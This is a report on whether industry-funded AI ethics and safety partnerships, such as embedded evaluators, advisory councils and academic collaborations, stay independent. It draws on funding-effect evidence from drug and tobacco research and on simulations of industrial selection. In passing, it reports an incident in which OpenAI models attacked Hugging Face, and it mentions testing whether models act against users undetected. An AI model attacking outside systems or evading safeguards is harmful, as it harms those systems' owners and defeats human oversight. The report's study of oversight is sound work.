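# When Industry-Funded Ethics and Safety Partnerships Stay Independent

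## What independence means and which partnerships are at stake

AI companies often bring in outsiders to judge their products and conduct, and pay them, host them or give them access to systems the public cannot see. Some of these outsiders sit on councils that advise on ethics or safety. Others study how people use chatbots, test new models for dangerous abilities, or speak for groups that AI products affect. The practice is older than the AI industry. Drug makers have long paid for clinical trials of their own products, and cigarette makers funded scientists for decades as the evidence against smoking accumulated. A large body of research on both industries examines how sponsors' money affects the work it funds. The record on AI partnerships is shorter, and much of it dates from 2026.

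In September of that year, the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with privileges close to an employee's. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) attribute the promise to public and political pressure, and observe that independent evaluation of AI still depends on the goodwill of a few companies. The law has begun to change this in some places. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit by people financially independent of them. Elsewhere, the company usually decides whether to allow outside evaluation, who does it, and on what terms.

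### Four kinds of partner

An external advisory body, such as OpenAI's council on well-being, is a board or council of outsiders that a company appoints to advise it on ethics or safety. The company gets advice and can tell the public that it consulted outsiders. Members can put their views to the people who build the product, and they get a title and sometimes a fee.

Academic collaborators are university researchers who take a company's grants, use its data or share its staff. They give the company research, access to recruits and a university's prestige, and they receive money, computing power and data that few universities could supply. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists some forms of this collaboration in AI: company-sponsored doctorates, joint grant programmes, and dual posts in which a scholar draws a company salary and publishes under a university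 affiliation.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its AI systems or checks its safety claims. The developer gets an outside check and a verdict to show customers and regulators, while the evaluator gets to see unreleased models and internal records and is sometimes paid. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced models, has had six staff inside Anthropic since October 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

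Civil society partners are nonprofits and advocacy groups, such as those focused on child safety or civil rights, that work with a company or take its money. They bring knowledge of the people a product may harm, and the company gains some credibility from the association. In return, they get funds and a chance to change the product before it ships.

These categories overlap, so an organisation's label is a poor guide to how independent it is. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the outside evaluation that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described at a workshop that year included recruited testers, government safety institutes, a collaboration with a Stanford research centre, and research on "democratic inputs to AI" that OpenAI itself funded.

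### Why companies and partners enter these arrangements

Much of the evidence about an AI system is held by the company that built it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic will not publish this information, but it can show it to evaluators and let them report their evidence and conclusions.

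Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A dangerous model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which it says arose from a problem much earlier in development than a final test could reach. Apollo was working to become an inside evaluator when it wrote this, so it had a reason to argue for the role, but its point about what outsiders cannot see doesn't depend on who makes it.

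Outside scrutiny can also improve the product. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so the example supports outside testing in general more than company-funded partnerships. Brundage and colleagues also see commercial motives for an audit, which can reassure customers and government buyers, may serve as evidence in court, and sets a company apart when it bids for contracts.

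Testing is also expensive. It takes staff, time and a lot of computing power, and public money for it is scarce. The shortage is worst in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Even critics of the present system tend to want companies to pay. Kalkar and colleagues, for example, propose compulsory fees paid into a fund the companies don't control.

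A researcher who refuses every such partnership remains free to say anything, but can study only the public product and the company's own documents. Those are enough to answer many questions, but usually not questions about unreleased models or about what a company knew and when.

### Independence, and what people mistake for it

In this report, independence means a partner's practical ability to reach a conclusion the funder dislikes, publish it, and keep working afterward. Each part can fail separately. A university team with full freedom to publish can't reach such a conclusion if it can't get the data. An evaluator with excellent data may find something bad but have no right to publish it. A group that does publish may lose its access, grant or next contract, leaving it unable to investigate further.

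Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation similarly. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing. They also need the means to run and repeat tests, and an institution that can keep going. In the documents of twelve African evaluation projects, a small sample, they found that teams which designed their own tests but relied on others for computing, funding or model access were at most partly independent. Their opening case is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which joined an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and are listed among the report's authors, but no document shows them running a model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, so the imbalance was between governments and had little to do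 with AI companies. The case still shows that a partner can take part in an evaluation, and get credit for it, without having much say over it.

Independence also comes in degrees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR is therefore freer to reach its own conclusions than to show the evidence for them.

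The most common mistake is to infer independence from formal status, such as a separate legal entity, a nonprofit charter or a board with no company employees on it. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators can "appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms", because developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions on their posts, has extensive formal protections. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' consent. Those rules protect a member who votes against the company. But the trust needs more money over time, and the Board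 relies on Meta to provide it. Some companies call even their internal audit teams independent because those teams have some separation from the product teams, a use of the word that Brundage and colleagues reject.

Neutrality differs from independence in that a neutral evaluator has no preferred finding. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have values and opinions about AI, but ask that these not settle the result in advance. An open opponent of an AI company may be independent of it without being neutral, while a fair-minded statistician on its payroll is neutral but not independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators came under attack in September 2026 for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good and has put much of its effort into the dangers of AI. That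 is a complaint about bias, and on its face it gives no reason to think the evaluators would go easy on a company. But such ties can also lead to leniency. Kalkar and colleagues pass on a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that evaluators and AI company staff share friends, professional circles and ideas about risk, which may weaken the evaluators' scrutiny.

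An evaluator can be independent and fair but still be wrong if it lacks competence. Anthropic lists expertise and independence as separate requirements for the evaluators it works with, and in practice the two conflict. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that make it, so a strict rule against shareholding would leave few people able to do the work.

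### Capture, conflict of interest and dependence

Capture occurs when a partner's questions, findings or silence come to serve the company whose conduct it set out to judge. This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. A research group that permanently drops a topic because the company's data do not cover it has moved some way towards capture, even if every paper it publishes is sound.

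The term "capture" is more familiar from the study of regulators. Birhane and colleagues use "regulatory capture" for cases where industry steers the agencies that oversee it, and "epistemic capture" for industry influence over universities and the media. A captured regulator writes weak rules or leaves strong ones unenforced. A partner has only information and a reputation, not legal powers, so capture affects what it studies and what it tells people. Both kinds of capture can occur together when an agency relies on research that a company has shaped. Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, so their results are better read as a catalogue of methods.

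A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as a fee, a shareholding or a hoped-for job, could sway someone's judgement about their main duty. The risk exists whether or not their judgement is actually swayed. An auditor who owns shares in the company has a conflict from the first day, but may still write a damning report. Conversely, a nonprofit's staff may own no shares and take no fees, yet the organisation may be unable to operate without the company's cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators could disclose their conflicts, which makes bias easier to see and manage. It treats a developer's control over access, notes and records as a different threat, which disclosure will not remove.

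A partner can depend on a company for money, access to models or data, legal permission, status and future work. Later sections discuss each kind of dependence separately.

- **Money.** Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and says itself that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports.
- **Access.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that followed looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
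- **Legal permission.** Researchers who probe a model risk legal threats as well as the loss of their access, Adan and colleagues note.
- **Status.** A seat on a company's council can help a career, and the company can decline to renew it.
- **Future work.** Brundage and colleagues argue that it is not enough to pay auditors the same whatever they find, because an auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access, hangs on a favourable report.

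It helps to ask who could take each resource away, and how quickly. Adan and colleagues did roughly this when they classified their projects. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the donor could not withdraw it at will during the funded period. They gave only partial marks for computing credits from a company.

### How to tell whether a partner is independent

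A partner's assurance that it is independent is weak evidence, because bias can affect what experts notice without their intending it. Outsiders therefore have to look for traces of that bias.

One method is to compare conclusions by funder. Researchers collect many studies of the same question, sort them by who paid, and count how many in each group favour the product. If company-funded studies do so more often than comparable studies with other funding, there is a funding effect. Reviews of drug research have found one. The result depends on whether the studies are comparable, and they may not be. A company may pay mainly for trials of its better products, or choose researchers whose honest methods already suit it, and unwelcome studies may never be published. The method also needs many studies, and AI evaluators have probably published too few similar reports for such a count to mean much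 yet.

One sign that a single partner is independent is a published finding that the company would rather not have seen. In December 2026, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). OpenAI had agreed beforehand that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). This is good evidence that Apollo can criticise the terms of its access, but not that it could publish an equally unwelcome finding about a model. A record with no adverse findings is harder to interpret, because the product may be safe or the partner may be timid.

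The third kind of trace, and the slowest to appear, is whether the company later renews the partner's contract, continues its grant, and lets the same people keep their access. At the 2024 workshop, Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face. A single lapsed contract proves little, since contracts also lapse for ordinary reasons, but a run of them after critical reports would be hard to explain that way.

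Comparisons by funder usually end in one of two numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies paid for 100 studies and 80 favoured the product, while 50 of 100 studies with other funding did. The risk ratio divides one share by the other: 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6. Company-funded studies were 1.6 times as likely to favour the product. ("Risk" is a habit of speech from medicine and means only the probability of whatever one is counting.)

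The odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, where the odds are the number of favourable studies divided by the number of unfavourable ones. The odds are 80 / 20 = 4 for the company-funded studies and 50 / 50 = 1 for the others, so the odds ratio is 4 / 1 = 4. That is two and a half times as large as the ratio of the favourable shares in the same studies, which is 80% / 50% = 1.6.

The two measures are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If 2 of the 100 company-funded studies had favoured the product, and 1 of the 100 others, the risk ratio would be 2 and the odds ratio about 2.02. But favourable conclusions are often common in research on commercial products, so an odds ratio of 4 should not be read as "four times as likely". For both measures, 1 means no difference between the groups. Reviews normally include a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with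 the data. If that range includes 1, the funder may have made no difference.

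## How far industry funding shifts conclusions in drug and tobacco research

According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing clinical trials by funder since the mid-1990s, and the main synthesis alone draws on more than 8,000 trials. Medicine suits this method because most trial reports name the funder and trials within a field are often similar enough to pool. The studies mostly agree on the direction of funding's effect, but its size depends on whether one counts favourable conclusions, counts favourable results, or measures how much benefit each trial reported.

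### What the pooled comparisons found

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the main review of the evidence, produced for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each of which sorted studies of drugs or medical devices by who paid for them. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results (what a study measured) and low for conclusions (what its authors wrote about the results).

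The number of extra favourable conclusions implied by a risk ratio of 1.34 depends on how often studies with other funding favour the product. *Randomised trials in context* cites Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl, who examined 546 registered trials of five classes of drug and found that half of the government-sponsored trials had a favourable outcome. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favour a product, the ratio means that 67 of every 100 company-funded studies do (50 × 1.34), with a range of about 60 to 76. Neutral and unfavourable conclusions fall from 50 to 33. If the company-funded studies had favoured the product at the independent rate, they would have produced about a quarter fewer favourable conclusions (17 of 67). That share is the same whatever the starting rate, since 1 − 1/1.34 ≈ 0.25.

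In the Bourgeois sample, 85% of company-sponsored trials were favourable, 1.7 times the rate for government-sponsored trials. Among trials with non-profit sponsors, 85% were favourable when a company had also contributed and 62% when none had. The ratio drops to about 1.4 if company-sponsored trials are compared with non-profit trials that had no company contribution, so the apparent effect of industry funding depends on the comparison group.

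Lundh and colleagues also examined whether weaker methods explained the bias, and found that they mostly did not. Company-funded studies did no worse on randomisation, on preventing staff from foreseeing the next patient's treatment, on dropout rates, or on reporting all planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received what (risk ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when researchers write up their findings, and a reader who checks only the methods section will miss it.

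### Whether companies just test better drugs

One objection to blaming funding for favourable results is that good products attract money. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, raised this objection to a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, which found that the odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid. Katan thought the study was careful, but five of the papers described outbreaks of food poisoning, which nobody would have asked a company to fund, and a producer planning a study will naturally pick a product that looks promising. Either would produce a gap in findings between funders without anyone distorting the results.

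*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses the objection that sponsored drugs may do better because they are better drugs, by comparing results for the same drug under different funders. It uses 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, in which different funders often tested the same pair of drugs. Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, and over the next decade and a half it was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding. If Effexor were simply the better drug, it should have come out ahead about as often regardless of who funded the trial.

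Three trials are too few to settle anything, so Oostrom repeated the comparison across every pair that had both kinds of funding. The calculation is easiest to follow for paroxetine, another antidepressant, in trials against a placebo. The figures are the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half:

| Who sponsored the trial | Paroxetine | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
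| Paroxetine's manufacturer | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Others | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Patients on placebo also did better in the manufacturer's trials, perhaps because those trials enrolled different people. Subtracting the placebo column removes whatever raised both figures equally. The effect of sponsorship for this pair is then 16 − 2 = 14 percentage points, the difference between the two differences.

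A regression combines all the pairs:

relative efficacy = α + β × sponsored + controls + (a constant for each drug in each pair) + error

Oostrom estimated that a drug's relative efficacy was 0.17 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.05) when it was sponsored, meaning that its maker or marketer was involved in the trial. The estimate controls for year of publication and rating scale. Relative efficacy is how far a drug beat the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective drug in the trial. Drugs beat these comparators by 0.35 standard deviations on average, so the difference with sponsorship was about half of the typical advantage. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective one in its trial, against an average of 39%.

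The constants resolve the objection. If Effexor really is better than Prozac, that advantage is present in every trial comparing the two and is included in Effexor's constant, so β measures only how the same drug's results against the same rival change with the funding. Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones. Simpler studies don't separate the effects of those choices from everything else. The 0.17 estimate excludes them, so it understates companies' influence on the literature as a whole, because picking a weak rival is also a way to get a good result.

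The trials could still differ in other ways. Companies tend to run theirs earlier in a drug's life, when favorable results that arose by chance may have helped it win approval. Adjusting for the time since approval lowers the estimate to 0.14. Giving large trials more weight lowers it to 0.10, and for antipsychotics alone it is 0.09 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for dose, trial length, age, sex and severity of illness hardly changes the estimate, although nobody can control for details missing from the trial reports, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

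In the study, the effect was 0.25 when every trial of a pair of drugs had industry funding and only the sponsoring company changed, but 0.16 when industry-funded trials were compared with trials that had no company sponsor. This difference is especially hard to explain by the quality of the drugs. It is what one would expect if rival companies each pull the result towards their own drug, while a government or university funder has no stake in either.

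### Unpublished trials and the effect of registration

Much of this effect seems to come from trials that companies don't publish. Oostrom used data on 77 unpublished trials to test whether good results made publication more likely. For sponsored drugs, each extra standard deviation of relative efficacy raised the chance of publication by 15 percentage points. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Publication bias also helps explain why the Cochrane reviewers found so little wrong with the methods of company-funded studies. Even if every published trial is sound, together they can mislead because the unpublished trials differ from them.

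How much of the 0.17 sponsorship effect publication bias explains depends on how many trials are missing. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials entered in the US government's public registry between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, so roughly three in four were missing. Oostrom used copies of the known unpublished trials to stand in for the missing ones. Adding each known unpublished trial once reduced the effect by 20%. Assuming that three more were missing for each of those reduced it by about half, and assuming that three were missing for every trial in the data reduced it by about 90%. These estimates depend on the missing trials resembling the known unpublished ones, and their margins of error are wide. Publication bias is probably the largest single cause, but it is safer to say that it explains most of the effect than to give an exact share.

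If missing trials cause the problem, a public record of every trial should reduce it. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish a new trial unless its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 in papers published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Oostrom also compared registered with unregistered trials and found almost no effect among the registered ones, but only 12% of the sample was registered, and that difference is statistically weaker. The timing is consistent with registration causing the drop, but the data cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the same years. A 2007 US law required investigators to report results, and journals and funders came to expect more openness.

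Registration does not force anyone to publish, as the 163 trials show. Companies may since have become better at reporting than academics. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline on writing trial protocols, cites a follow-up of 326 trials whose protocols were approved in 2012. Companies had posted results in a registry for 84% of the trials they sponsored, while academic and other investigators had done so for 16% of theirs. After ten years, 21% of all the trials were still unpublished.

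### The passive smoking reviews

The gap was far larger in tobacco research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on whether breathing other people's smoke damages health. Two assessors, who did not know who had written the articles or what the study was testing, rated each article's quality and helped classify its conclusion. Thirty-nine of the reviews (37%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those 39. Authors counted as having ties if they were known to have taken the industry's money or joined in activities it sponsored.

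Barnes and Bero controlled for differences in the reviews' quality, topic, year of publication and peer review status, any of which might have explained the split. Only affiliation with the industry predicted a "not harmful" conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is so wide because very few reviews went against the pattern, but even its lower end indicates a very strong association.

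The 88.4 is an odds ratio, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the Cochrane risk ratio of 1.34. Unaffiliated authors wrote at most 77 reviews, ten of which concluded "not harmful", a rate of at least 13%. With a 13% rate, an odds ratio of 88.4 corresponds to about 93% among affiliated authors, so the risk ratio would be roughly 7. The drug risk ratio also has a ceiling that the tobacco odds ratio lacks, because if half of independent studies already favour a product, company-funded studies can be at most twice as likely to favour it.

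A ratio of 7 is still much larger than 1.34, and several differences between drug trials and passive smoking reviews probably contribute to the gap. A drug trial's protocol specifies in advance which outcome to measure, and the resulting number limits what the authors can conclude. A reviewer decides which studies to count, how much weight to give each one and how much doubt justifies withholding a verdict. Many drugs also work, so honest and biased trials will often agree. Passive smoking is harmful, so a review that found otherwise had to discount a good deal of evidence. Some of the affiliated authors may also have held their views before the industry approached them, in which case part of the association reflects whom the industry chose. The next section covers this selection.

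### Weaker and contrary evidence

In the Cochrane review, company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true difference could go either way. Only four papers contributed, and Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as very low in quality. This uncertainty matters for AI because a safety evaluator's job is much closer to looking for harms than to measuring benefits. One case shows that harms can go unreported, though not how often this happens. *Comparing the clinical trial characteristics of industry-funded trials and non-industry-funded trials* describes a paroxetine trial in adolescents whose original report called the drug effective and generally well tolerated. A 2015 reanalysis of the raw data found it no better than placebo on any planned measure of efficacy, with possible side effects that included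 self-injury and suicide. According to the same paper, the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had manipulated the data and played down the harms.

The evidence is also less clear when researchers compare the size of the benefit instead of counting favourable verdicts. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials. Each study compared company-funded trials with others on the same medical question, which removes some of the differences that distort a simple count. They divided the odds ratio from the company-funded trials by the odds ratio from the rest, so a value below 1 means that company-funded trials reported larger benefits. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they could not show that funding made a difference.

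The researchers split the studies into two groups, as they had planned in advance, and the groups gave different results. Studies that looked only at whether a company had paid gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Studies that looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the design, conduct, analysis or reporting gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), which means that trials with a funder in that position exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average. The researchers asked for confirmation because the finding differs from earlier work. If it holds up, a company's control over the research matters more than its funding, and a partnership that takes a company's money but keeps the company out of the work has a better chance of staying independent.

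*Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* provides similar evidence from 82 company-funded trials. Where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, 81% of trials favoured the drug, compared with 63.3% where it did not. Funders may well have kept control of the trials they expected to succeed, so the gap is only suggestive.

A larger test of the effect on benefits is under way. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe COMFIT, a database of 4,936 trials from 17 earlier studies. A preliminary analysis of the largest study, which supplied about a fifth of the trials, gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), again in the direction of exaggerated benefits. The main results are expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark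 and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*. In their 2025 guideline, which is a fair guide to the evidence for now, Hróbjartsson and colleagues treat the link between industry funding and favourable conclusions as established, and the link with larger reported benefits as less certain.

Some reviews have found no association, but most of them had little chance of finding one. In *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013) examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres meant to aid digestion. Funding made no significant difference to most outcomes or to the trial authors' overall conclusions, although conclusions about weight gain did vary with the funder. But only 11 of the trials had funding from outside the industry, while 40 had industry support and 16 didn't report their funding. A gap like the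 one in the Cochrane review would mean favourable results in about 27 of the 40 industry-supported trials and 5 or 6 of the 11 others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The reviewers also counted a trial as industry-funded if a company had only donated the formula, which may have diluted any effect.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of heart disease trials, has the same problem. It found no link between funding and the size of the benefit (a ratio of 1.01), but 88% of its trials had industry money, which left few for comparison. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found a positive main outcome in 46.9% of industry-funded hand surgery trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the ratio of the two percentages is 1.26,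 almost exactly the Cochrane figure for favourable results, so the study is better read as too small to detect the usual effect than as evidence against it.

*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports that 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 67% of the others, a significant difference and a ratio of 1.27. Among trials that compared the treatment with another active drug, the figures were 85% and 71%, and among trials that compared it with a placebo or nothing, they were 89% and 80%. Neither of these smaller gaps was significant, which may only reflect the smaller number of trials in each group. The smaller gaps would also fit Oostrom's finding that companies gain part of their advantage through what they choose to test a drug against.

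*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited clinical trials published since 2019. Companies had helped to fund 409 of them, and 364 of those (89%) favoured the company's product. There is no publicly funded comparison group for that figure. Striking successes probably also attract more citations than failures, so the most cited trials would lean towards favourable results whoever funded them.

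The study could only compare full with partial company funding. It found that 92% of trials funded entirely by companies were favourable, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Siena and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

In the study, company employees were listed as authors on 354 of the 600 trials, but as first author on only 27. Company statisticians took part in the analysis of 280 trials and were the only analysts in 125. Of the 303 trials funded wholly by industry, 92% made their full protocol available, compared with 72% of the others, but outsiders could already obtain the data for only one of the 303. Without the data, outsiders cannot reanalyze these trials as researchers did for paroxetine in 2015.

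### What carries over to AI

An AI company that pays for an evaluation of its own model has much in common with a drug company that pays for a trial. It knows more about the product than any outsider, can lose a lot of money from an unwelcome finding, and often holds results it has no duty to publish. Because the funding effect does not depend on anything specific to drugs, it would be surprising if AI research were free of it. However, the drug figures cannot simply be applied to AI, because the conditions that made the effect measurable in drug research are mostly absent in AI research.

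Drug researchers largely agree on what to measure. In Oostrom's data, 85% of the antidepressant trials used the same depression scale, with a standard definition of a patient who responds to treatment. AI evaluators have no common scale for judging whether a model is deceptive or a safeguard is adequate, and they often design their own tests. This makes results hard to compare between funders and leaves more room for judgement in choosing a test and describing the results. It is even unclear which findings a company would welcome, since a report that a model has advanced hacking skills may alarm regulators and impress customers.

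Many AI partners also produce work closer to a review article than to a trial. A safety evaluator may read internal documents, interview staff, run some tests and then judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, and an advisory council may give only an opinion. Both can select and weigh evidence as freely as the people who reviewed the passive smoking research could. The tobacco figure reflects an extreme case and is not a forecast for AI, but 1.34 may be too low a guess for work that depends so heavily on judgement.

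The second missing condition is an authority that sees unpublished work. US drug companies submit their trial reports to the Food and Drug Administration when they seek approval. The reviews that supplied Oostrom's data used the agency's files, freedom of information requests and public registries to find trials that never appeared in a journal. No regulator receives every test that AI companies and their partners run. If a company commissions five evaluations and publishes the best two, outsiders have no list that would show the other three exist. Selective publication, which registration seems to have reduced in medicine, is therefore the hardest kind of bias to detect in AI.

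The third difference is replication. Researchers compared Effexor with Prozac in 17 trials, and neither drug changed during that time, whereas a new AI model may get only one or two outside evaluations before its developer replaces it. In principle, AI studies are easier to replicate, because two teams can run the same test on identical copies of a model without recruiting patients or adjusting for differences between hospitals. If only one team took the developer's money, a difference between their reports would be better evidence of a funding effect than most drug studies can offer. For an unreleased model, though, the unfunded team would need the developer's permission to take part.

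## How companies shape research by choosing people and questions

A company can skew a body of research without anyone altering a finding. Researchers who study the same question often have good reasons to use different methods, and some methods produce unfavorable results less often than others. If a company funds the researchers who already use those methods, they publish more, and anyone who judges by the bulk of the published work gets a more favorable picture. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

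Suppose 100 labs study whether a product does harm, and each publishes one paper a year. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. Together, 40% of their papers report harm (30 + 10 out of 100). Now suppose a company funds the second fifty labs, which lets each publish five papers a year. Those labs report harm in 50 of their 250 papers, while the unfunded labs still report it in 30 of 50. The share of papers reporting harm falls to 80 out of 300, or about 27%, even though no lab changed its method or altered its results.

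Sorting these papers by funder would show a funding effect. The funded labs clear the product in 80% of their papers and the others in 40%, a risk ratio of 2, although no researcher has favored a sponsor. A careful reader could correct for this by sorting the papers by method, since the rates are still 60% and 20%, and then asking which method is better. This is harder to do once one method has become the standard.

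### The heart drugs behind the idea

Holman and Bruner take their main case from cardiology. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, so in the 1970s it seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppress arrhythmias to prevent heart attacks. Harvard professor Bernard Lown proposed this in 1979 but warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients died.

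Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged the drugs by whether they suppressed the arrhythmia. That took days or weeks, whereas a study of survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies turned to Morganroth and Winkle, convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should assess such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker at the conference called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Arrhythmia suppression gradually became the default measure, even among researchers with no company funding.

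In 1989, a randomised trial that measured deaths found that the drugs sharply increased them. Doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely by then, and estimates of the resulting deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that the companies had no need to corrupt anyone. In 1978, before working with industry, Morganroth recommended the same methods as in 1986, and several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. This is good evidence that the money did not create their views, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because funding can also make people slower to change their minds. Winkle did change course, after spotting potentially deadly side effects and starting more rigorous studies, and the companies cancelled the contracts, which other researchers could presumably see.

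### Simulating an honest field

To rule out even unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated a field in which funding cannot affect what anyone believes or how they work. Twenty researchers compare two options, which can be thought of as no drug (A) and a drug (B). A's true success rate is 50% and B's is 45%. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option they currently think is better, then revises that opinion using their own and their colleagues' results. They do this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

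The researchers differ in two respects. Some run more trials per round than others (between 50 and 100 to begin with), and each has a method that makes A and B look somewhat better or worse than they are. The simulation draws each person's apparent success rates from a normal distribution centred on the true rates, and its variance sets how much methods differ across the field. In each round there is also a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone already there, and productive researchers are likelier to be copied:

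chance of copying researcher k = k's trials per round / everyone's trials per round

The company then funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, it funds anyone who sees the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. The money only pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 per round.

Even without a company, the field settled on the better option less often as methods grew more varied. A small amount of company funding made that outcome noticeably rarer, and larger amounts made it rarer still. Funded researchers produced more of the evidence that others learned from and trained more of the newcomers. In the toy case above, a new lab that chose its method in proportion to the number of papers using it would copy the funded group five times out of six (250 of 300 papers). When all the researchers used the same method, the company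 had no basis for selecting among them, so its money made no difference.

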